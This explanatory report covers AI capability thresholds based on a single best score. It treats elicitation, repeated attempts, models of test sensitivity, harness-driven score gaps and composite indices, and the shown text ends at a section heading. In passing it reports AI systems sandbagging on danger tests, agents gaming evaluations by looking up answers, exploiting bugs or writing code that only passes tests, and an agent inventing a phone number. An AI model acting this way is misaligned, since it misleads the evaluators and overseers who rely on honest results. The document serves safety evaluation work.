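# Defining AI capability thresholds by the highest score on a single measure

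## What a single-measure capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator classes an AI system as dangerous or notable, or at which extra safeguards are required. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out multi-step tasks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Developers publish capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that tie each threshold to safeguards. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared twelve of these policies and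 found capability thresholds in nine, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

A single-measure threshold depends on one number only. A system crosses it when its best result on one measure reaches a value fixed beforehand.

### The rule and the choices inside it

Let $m$ stand for the system and $E$ for the set of conditions under which an evaluator tests it. Each condition $e$ in $E$ settles how the test runs: the wording of the instructions, the tools on offer, the computing budget, the number of attempts. Under condition $e$ the system earns a score $s(m,e)$, and its capability is the highest of these scores:

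$$C(m) = \max_{e \in E} s(m,e)$$

The system crosses the threshold when $C(m) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the cut-off value on the measure.

This highest score is usually called upper-bound performance, meaning the best result a system can produce under favourable conditions rather than its average result. Evaluators look for it through elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at the level the evaluation calls for. Some of that work goes into the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Under the guidance, evaluators should score all models in the same way but may vary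 the prompts when the aim is to learn what a model is capable of. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. In the formula, two systems share the set $E$ but may reach their maxima at different points in it.

Someone still has to choose the measure, the conditions, the cut-off and what happens after a crossing. The formula settles none of these.

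Even a narrow skill can be measured in several ways. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of discovering software vulnerabilities, where a threshold could be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or "high-school level" performance. Measures other than skill tests can also be used, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Another is log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text held out of its training. Lower log-perplexity is better, so the inequality is reversed for that measure.

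The set $E$ also needs a limit, because an evaluator with unlimited money and expertise could retrain a model into something else. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, sets this limit using a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse the system and with what resources. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* allows fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), prompt engineering and extra software in a test of maximal capability. It asks evaluators to consider a specific adversary, such as a thief who has the model's files but little computing power, rather than one with unlimited resources.

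Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for errors in the risk estimate, which places the cut-off $\tau$ somewhat below the level at which danger seems to begin. Crossing the threshold can stop a release outright or only start a discussion. In the worked example that Gekker and colleagues use, experts receive the scores and make the decision.

To see how much depends on these choices, suppose a developer tests a hypothetical system called Alder on two sets of tasks, one in cyber-attack and one in laboratory biology. Alder's score on each set is the percentage of tasks it solves.

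| Conditions | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 31 | 58 |
| Tools and a tuned prompt, one attempt | 46 | 62 |
| Tools and a tuned prompt, ten attempts, any success counts | 68 | 66 |

With a cut-off of 60, Alder crosses on the cyber tasks only if $E$ includes the ten attempts, but it crosses on biology once it has tools. If the regulator believes that danger begins at 70 and leaves no margin, Alder passes as safe on both. A margin of ten points would make it cross on both, even though the model itself is the same.

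Because $C(m)$ is a maximum, adding a condition to $E$ can raise it or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Measurement error aside, an evaluator who finds a result above the cut-off can therefore conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, while one who finds only results below it can conclude only that none of the conditions tried reached the cut-off.

People use "upper bound" both for the best result so far and for a ceiling that the system's ability does not exceed. Developers need the ceiling. They justify releasing their models partly by pointing to upper bounds on risk, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity. The post gives an example where the ceiling was too high to be of much use. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete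 at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the estimated horizon at 50% success was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours. The model already solved more than 80% of the tasks in METR's suite, which left too few hard tasks to estimate the horizon precisely.

### Best over attempts and best over domains

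"Alder's best score is 68" can mean that 68 is the best Alder does on cyber tasks when the evaluator varies the conditions and allows repeated tries. It can also mean that 68, Alder's cyber score, is its highest score across all the domains the developer tested.

The best over attempts is the highest score from repeated tries at the same task. It can be much higher than the single-try score. A system with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task, for example, will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. Which figure to use depends on the harm. An attacker who can check each attempt in private and discard the failures benefits from all ten tries. If the first failure would alert the target, the single-try score applies, which for Alder is 46.

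The best over domains compares different abilities. If $C_d(m)$ is the system's capability in domain $d$, the quantity is

$$\max_{d} C_d(m)$$

and a system crosses when any one domain is high enough. Safety frameworks have roughly this shape. In the description that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives, assessments ask whether a model has "any of the prespecified capabilities". The word "prespecified" matters a good deal here, because a maximum over all possible tasks would catch nearly everything. A pocket calculator outperforms every living person at long division.

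Taking the highest raw score across domains also assumes that a 60 in cyber is equivalent to a 60 in biology, but there is no reason to believe this when the two sets of tasks are unrelated. Setting a separate cut-off for each domain avoids this assumption. If the cut-offs are 70 for cyber and 65 for biology, Alder crosses the threshold on biology, even though its cyber score is higher.

A regulator might instead average the domains into a composite score, one number calculated from many test results. With tools and one attempt, Alder averages 54, which is below a cut-off of 60, even though it scores 62 in biology. Unlike a maximum, an average can hide a high score in one domain when scores in others are low.

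### Why safety assessors want the best result and buyers the average

A firm that buys a system to handle customers' refunds will run it thousands of times and pay for each mistake, so it cares about how the system usually performs. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton University researchers submitted to the US standards agency, makes the buyer's case using data from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. An agent that succeeds on a task 70% of the time may fail on any given attempt, and the buyer cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail. The researchers found that accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They call the findings preliminary, and the set of benchmarks was small.

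An average score can understate danger because it includes the many occasions when nobody was trying very hard. People who misuse a system choose their own conditions, and some need to succeed only once. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that what a system can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, so the best case works as an early warning. They had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention and at a total cost of about 1,000 dollars. The team then told Apple to expect automated spam submissions.

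However, this was only one app. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a single success proves a task is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or over a stated number of attempts, next to the headline result. That advice also suits thresholds, because it matters whether Alder reaches a cut-off in ten tries for a few dollars or in ten thousand tries.

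Decades ago, psychologists drew the same distinction between tests of what a person can do and tests of what the person does day to day. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) had 167 MBA students rate one another's teamwork, both during the normal course of a term and over a five-day period meant to call for their best. Ability predicted both ratings, but motivation predicted only the ordinary one, presumably because everyone tries hard when the stakes are high and the period is short. The parallel with AI is imperfect because people supply the extra effort themselves, whereas with an AI system much of it comes from the evaluator, in prompts, tools and money. A low maximum may therefore reflect either a weak model or too little effort by the evaluator.

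### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A rule that applies when a number reaches a cut-off can measure something other than capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold limits training compute. A capability threshold specifies abilities beyond which a system needs additional safety measures. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, US aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

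Risk depends on more than the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate it for each route to harm as

$$H = N \times P \times h$$

where $H$ is the expected harm per year, $N$ the number of attempts per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm from one success. A more capable system may raise $P$, and cheap automation may raise $N$. But the same model behind a service open only to trusted customers, or free for anyone to download and alter, has one value of $C(m)$ and very different values of $H$.

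The further a measure is from harm, the easier it is to take. Developers know their training compute early and can forecast it, but it is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Everyone cares about risk itself, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capability is closer to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model.

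Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes much the same view and calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise". It relies on Koessler and colleagues for its definitions, so it is not independent confirmation, and it represents the position of companies that had already chosen capability thresholds. It acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release.

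### The case for a single number

A numerical threshold can be set before anyone knows the result. Companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance gives companies less room to do this. Their argument is about risk thresholds, but it applies to any limit set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without such a limit, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

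Outsiders can also check a numerical threshold. The Seoul commitments include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and many verbal thresholds are hard to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' policies, gives one developer a lower grade for thresholds that depend on "material uplift". Uplift is how much a system improves what a person can do, compared with the tools they already have. The developer proposed a sound way to measure it, comparing people with and without the model, but never specified how large a difference would count as material.

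Gekker and colleagues ask that a threshold be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and allow experts to agree from the results whether a system has crossed it. They want people to argue about the threshold while designing the test, not when a finished model is awaiting release. A single number helps with convenience and agreement, but it doesn't make the threshold correspond to the threat, because a test can give a clear score while measuring something irrelevant.

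A single measure also makes systems easier to compare. Each system gets one number, so any two can be ranked, and a regulator can hold every company to the same cut-off. Companies' own thresholds do not currently allow this. Anterola and colleagues point out that in the 2025 versions of the companies' frameworks, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber depended on what the model could do, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much expected harm it would add. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. They fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with strict thresholds comes under pressure to match a rival whose looser ones nobody can audit, and they propose common minimum thresholds with a shared way of measuring.

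They only partly succeeded in specifying those minimums. For cyber, they produced a calculation, but chose its attack volumes, success probabilities and release-condition multipliers for illustration. For biology, they found the public evidence too thin to support any number.

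## Estimating the highest performance a system can reach

A common minimum threshold would need an agreed way to estimate $C(m)$, the highest score a system can reach under the permitted conditions. Because evaluators can't observe $C(m)$ directly, they try a few conditions out of a very large set, run each one a limited number of times and keep the best result. The gap between that result and the true maximum depends on the number of attempts, the sensitivity of the tests and how well the harness suits the model. It also depends on what counts as being able to do a task, which is unclear for a system that succeeds one time in twenty.

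### Being able to do something rarely

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, adapts theories of human ability to language models. They propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents. Their subject is general ability, such as being able to hit a home run, rather than being able to hit one off the next pitch. This conditional definition separates ability from any particular performance, so a model that fails because of a confusing prompt may still have the ability.

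Suppose Alder, the hypothetical system with a cyber score of 68, breaks into a certain test network in 5% of its attempts. A short program that starts sixty attempts and keeps whichever one works will get in about 95% of the time. Whether Alder "can" break in therefore depends on whether that program counts as part of Alder.

Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as only the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. They treat everything around it as a background condition of the test, including the procedure that picks the next token from those scores, any hidden instructions and any tools. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and suggest that if evaluators hold some piece of surrounding software fixed in every test, they may as well treat it as part of the model. Software that chains many model calls together in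 complex ways may even amount to a new model. On this view, a regulator who worries about the sixty-attempt program, which an attacker can write in an afternoon, should say that the threshold applies to Alder plus the program.

They also distinguish what a model can do alone from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it on its own.

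*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which describes a way of choosing new training data to repair a model's weaknesses, defines capability differently, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. One failed item does not establish a weakness, because the cause could be an unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. By the same definition, one success would not establish a capability either. This definition is better suited to choosing training data than to assessing safety, because a single working attack can be enough to do the harm. A threshold on best performance therefore has to state a success rate and a number of attempts, or two evaluators with identical results could disagree about whether the system crossed it.

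### What repeated attempts can show

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |

An evaluator usually has to reason in the other direction, from results to the unknown rate. After $n$ failures and no success, the highest rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is

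$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a system fails a task in all ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%. A system with a higher success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all ten times. The bound is 95% after a single failure, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring it down to 5% and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

If Alder's success rate were 26%, another ten attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. An attacker with the same budget as the evaluator could therefore expect to get in, even though an evaluator who had watched Alder fail ten times might reasonably feel reassured.

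The formulas assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by one model on one task often are not. If Alder lacks some necessary piece of knowledge, it will fail the thousandth attempt for the same reason as the first. An average benchmark score of 5% can mean that the system solves one task in twenty every time and the rest never, or that it solves every task one time in twenty. With ten attempts per task, the first system still solves 5% of the tasks, while the second solves about 40%. Evaluators can tell these systems apart only by recording successes for each task.

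### The highest danger detected

The tests themselves also have gaps. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how those gaps distort the estimate. They place all tests on one scale of severity, $y$. At time $t$ the most advanced system has a true danger level $y_t$, which rises over time and which nobody can see. The evaluator runs the tests and reports the highest level at which any of them detected danger:

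$$\hat{y} = \sup\{\,y : M(y) = 1\,\}$$

Here $M(y)=1$ means that the tests detected a capability at level $y$, and $\sup$ (supremum) picks out the highest such level.

The model represents the quality of the tests with a sensitivity function, $r(y)$, which is the rate at which the tests detect that a system can reach level $y$, leaving aside any tests for more severe dangers. This rate is high where evaluators have built many good tests and close to zero where they have built none. The model also assumes that a system fails every test for a danger above $y_t$, which rules out false alarms, and that its chance of passing an easier test does not depend on whether it failed a harder one.

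With these assumptions the distribution of the estimate follows in a few steps. Take a thin slice of the scale, of width $du$, at level $u$. The tests in that slice detect the danger with probability $r(u)\,du$ and miss it with probability $1 - r(u)\,du$. The estimate ends up at or below some level $y$ only if every slice between $y$ and the true level $y_t$ misses. Multiplying all those misses together, and letting the slices become infinitely thin, gives

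$$P(\hat{y} \leq y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral is the total sensitivity of the tests between $y$ and the true value. More testing in that range makes the estimate less likely to stay below $y$.

If the sensitivity is a constant $k$ and $y_t$ is well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is about $1/k$ below the true level on average. Bova and colleagues describe this bias as positive, but they define it as the expected estimate minus the true level, which makes it negative.

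The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold $y^*$ is

$$P(\hat{y} \geq y^*) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Only tests above the threshold appear in this formula, so tests just below $y^*$ do not help detect a crossing, however many there are or how good they are. If sensitivity is constant, the tests are more likely to detect a system far past the threshold than one that has just crossed it.

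The following scenarios use a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the reported results.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
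| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

Weak testing at every capability level does surprisingly well in this model, because the system keeps passing new tests as it improves, and each one gives the regulator another chance to notice that it has crossed the threshold. The regulator is more likely to miss the crossing when the weak tests also run out shortly after the threshold. If the regulator had set the threshold above the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing would have exceeded 80% for both sets of tests.

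If evaluators put nearly all their effort into tests above level 6, they notice the crossing about one step later than with even testing, but until then their estimate is far too low and they get little warning. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current estimate, their errors accumulate, because they base each guess about where to test next on an earlier underestimate.

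They also simulate a race between companies in which spending on new tests falls as the commercial rewards grow. The early tests work well, and the bias shrinks for a while. Then the systems outgrow the tests, and a large bias appears just past the threshold, possibly after the public has come to believe that the dangers are well understood.

These numbers are all illustrative. Bova and colleagues concluded that they could not yet estimate $r(y)$ from the published evaluations they examined, which came from METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also note that a system may deliberately underperform when it recognises a danger test, so sensitivity could fall as the danger grows. Low scores from such a system would not show that its ability is low.

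### When the observed maximum is too high

In this model, the estimate never exceeds the system's true maximum performance, because the model has no false alarms (recorded successes that aren't genuine). Real tests do have false alarms, so an observed maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum only if the success that produced it was genuine.

Noise alone can raise the highest score. If an evaluator tries ten harnesses on 100 tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every harness, chance will spread the scores by around five percentage points either side of 50%, and the highest will average about 58%. The evaluator would then report 58% and wrongly credit good elicitation for the increase. The evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the best harness on one set of tasks and then scoring it on a fresh set.

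Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is misleading when guessing is easy. On a quiz with four options per question, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time. The rule makes sense only if the user can recognise which attempt worked, as an attacker can when a login succeeds.

Leaked answers have a similar effect, because a model trained on the solution can reproduce it without being able to work it out. Some systems also cheat. Kapoor and colleagues point to work in which agents looked up answers online, exploited bugs in the evaluation, or wrote code that passed the tests but was not good enough for real use. So someone should read the record of what a system did before an evaluator treats its high score as proof that it crossed a threshold.

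### Two harnesses for one model

On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of machine intelligence, published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game, and ARC Prize measures how many actions a system needs compared with the typical person who completed the same level.

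ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep working from it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

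| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

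The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, so it is fairer to compare 62.7% with 98.6%, both at maximum effort. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between the performance one evaluator got from a model and what a better method could get, was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. The higher scores also cost less at every effort level, so a bigger budget could not have made up for the weaker harness.

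If a regulator had set a cut-off of 90, Astra would have crossed it with one harness and stayed well below it with the other. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models fairly, by giving every company's model the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with features its own developer designed for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a threshold on best performance, provided the regulator expects users to have those features.

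Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found a gap for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's low scores puzzled OpenAI's staff, because it had solved long-standing mathematical problems and beaten a Pokémon game. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. A developer has an interest in showing that a test understates its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own runs on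 Astra suggest the same.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a much larger claim for its open-source harness. It reports that score for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model whose existing score was 30.16%. Because this is a company's result for its own product, it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's runs until someone independent repeats it.

Some harnesses add so much that the score no longer measures the model alone. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built search programs and planners for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This fits Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that adding enough software around a model makes a new system.

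### Two solved problems or five

The effect of attempts and money is clearer in mathematics, where a computer can check a solution beyond reasonable doubt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult. To solve one, a system has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

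The design rules out most of the ways a score can be too high. Models could not have memorised a finished solution, because none existed. The systems had no internet access, and a separate program rechecked every proof from scratch, accepting it only if it proved the exact statement from Lean's standard axioms.

Each system got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Astra then got further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and solved five conjectures at least once.

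| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's score is therefore 3% under the fixed rules and 7% across all attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts only the 3% as a benchmark result. The research institute, which created the test, wants a score that is comparable between models, and the extra attempts followed no fixed plan. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem.

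Of the five problems Astra solved, it solved two on every attempt and another two once in three attempts. Of the 63 it never solved, it tried 56 between two and five times each. By the formula above, five failures on a problem are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, and two failures with a rate of up to 78%. The five solved problems are a solid lower bound on what Astra can do, but the failures do little to establish an upper bound.

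Even the fixed-budget score depended on the prices used to calculate costs. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the testers' software used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. The attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1, a question about sets of whole numbers that dates back to 1931, because it had cost $405. The same run would have scored three if the limit had been $405.

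The test may also miss mathematical ability that a system has. A correct argument gets no credit until the system writes it in Lean, which can take more work than the argument itself. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, according to Epoch AI, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The solutions came from outside Epoch's tests, so they cannot simply be added to Astra's score, but they show how quickly a claim that no system has solved a problem can go out of date.

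Developers also publish their successes and not their failures, a weakness in their announcements that the mathematician Terence Tao raised in a 2026 lecture cited by Adamczewski and Bloom. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many. A valid proof still counts under a rule about the best result, even if other attempts failed. But without knowing about the failures, an assessor can't tell what the proof cost or how often the system could repeat it, and needs both to judge whether anyone could exploit the same ability for harm.

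### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks are poorly suited to finding a system's maximum performance. A benchmark needs dozens or hundreds of tasks to give a stable average, and few evaluators can afford to spend thousands of dollars on each one. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 on a single task, having Claude write a C compiler. Benchmarks also count failures that have little to do with the skill being tested, such as when a CAPTCHA blocks the agent.

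Their alternative is the open-world evaluation. Evaluators choose one or a handful of long tasks in a real setting, usually ones that would take a person days or weeks. They give the agent a generous budget, help it past incidental obstacles and study its logs instead of relying on a single score. In the first of a planned series of these evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app.

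That project also shows that a total cost can be very misleading. Building and submitting the app took only about $25 of the roughly $1,000 spent. Nearly all the rest went on having the agent check every few minutes whether Apple had approved the app, which Apple took ten days to do. A spammer would check less often, and would have to set up the agent only once, which took about eight hours of work and $50. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the team did not notice until later.

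Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being tested. They reason that an agent that completes a task has shown it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test. This reasoning applies only to successes, because a system that knows it is being tested could fail deliberately.

They acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. Such evaluations are hard to repeat, partly because the internet changes and may come to contain hints or finished solutions. Results can vary more between two runs of one agent than between different agents, so the method cannot rank agents. Judging the work may require an expert, and the logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. When humans help, it is also hard to tell how much of the success belongs to the agent. In one experiment, researchers asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work as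 a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and tried to game the task, but one succeeded with human guidance.

The lack of comparability is the most serious of these problems for a single-measure threshold. A regulator cannot hold every company to one cut-off if one model is tested on an app store project and another on a compiler. The cost and unusual setup of a best case matter less, since attackers choose their own conditions. Open-world evaluations are most useful as a check on other tests. If a company argues from benchmark scores that its model cannot do something, one documented success in an open-world evaluation refutes the claim.

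Single runs are less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a model that fails its only run could still have a success rate of up to 95%.

### Margins for what the tests miss

Developers used to have a simpler argument, which was that if a model failed at tasks much easier than a dangerous one, they could assume it would fail at the dangerous one too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how this worked while harder benchmarks kept appearing, and how it was ceasing to work by early 2026 as models approached the maximum scores. Without tasks that a model clearly fails, the evaluator has to add a safety margin to the measured score.

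Bova and colleagues do not calculate such a margin, but their model implies one. Suppose that danger begins at $y^*$ and the regulator places the alarm lower, at $y^* - g$. With constant sensitivity $k$, a system that has just reached $y^*$ sets off the alarm with probability

$$1 - e^{-kg}$$

For a 95% chance of an alarm, $g$ has to be about $3/k$. In the scenarios above, tests with a sensitivity of 2 need a margin of 1.5 units. No margin can make up for tests that are not sensitive enough. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 need a margin of 6 units, but the threshold is only 5 units above the bottom of the scale, so the alarm would have to be set below zero, where it would go off for every system.

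The ARC-AGI-3 results show roughly how large a margin would have to be to cover real elicitation gaps. With a cut-off of 90 again, an evaluator who had only the Standard harness and used a margin of ten points would have missed Astra at maximum effort. Flagging it would have taken a margin of more than 27 points at maximum effort and more than 72 at low effort. Margins that wide would also flag many models that are far below the cut-off. An evaluator also can't measure the gap on one model and apply it to the next, since for Astra alone it ranged from 36 to 80 points depending on a single setting.

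Spending money on better elicitation may therefore help more than widening the margin. A developer could ask a second, independent team to beat the first team's score, and treat any improvement as a sign of how much the first team missed. The estimate would still hold only for the harnesses that exist at the time. Outsiders keep building new ones after release, as the makers of the Strands harness did for Claude Opus 5, so a model that scored below a cut-off when it was tested may cross it months later without being changed.

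## Combining many tests into one score

A better harness can raise a model's score on one test, but a regulator who wants a threshold for general ability has to combine many tests into one number. The obvious method, averaging the percentages, is fair only if every model takes the same tests. Evaluators keep moving to harder tests, because the older ones stop being informative once most models score near 100%. A model that averages 80% on easy tests from 2023 may therefore be weaker than one that averages 40% on hard tests from 2026.

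The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each model. In mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks. It uses statistics adapted from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded that work and some of its staff took part, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

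### A capability, a difficulty and a slope

The index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Together these predict the model's score on the benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is an estimate based on many scores, unlike $C(m)$, the highest score on one measure. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. As capability rises above that difficulty, the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the slope determines how fast it rises.

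Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

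A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. How steeply a benchmark's score rises with capability reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in writing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates models well, but only near that level. Varying the difficulty a lot lets the test cover a wide range but leaves few questions at any one level, so the results are noisier.

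Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program set every capability and difficulty to zero and every slope to one, then adjusted them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time.

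Epoch AI has since replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. It also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

### Linking tests that have no models in common

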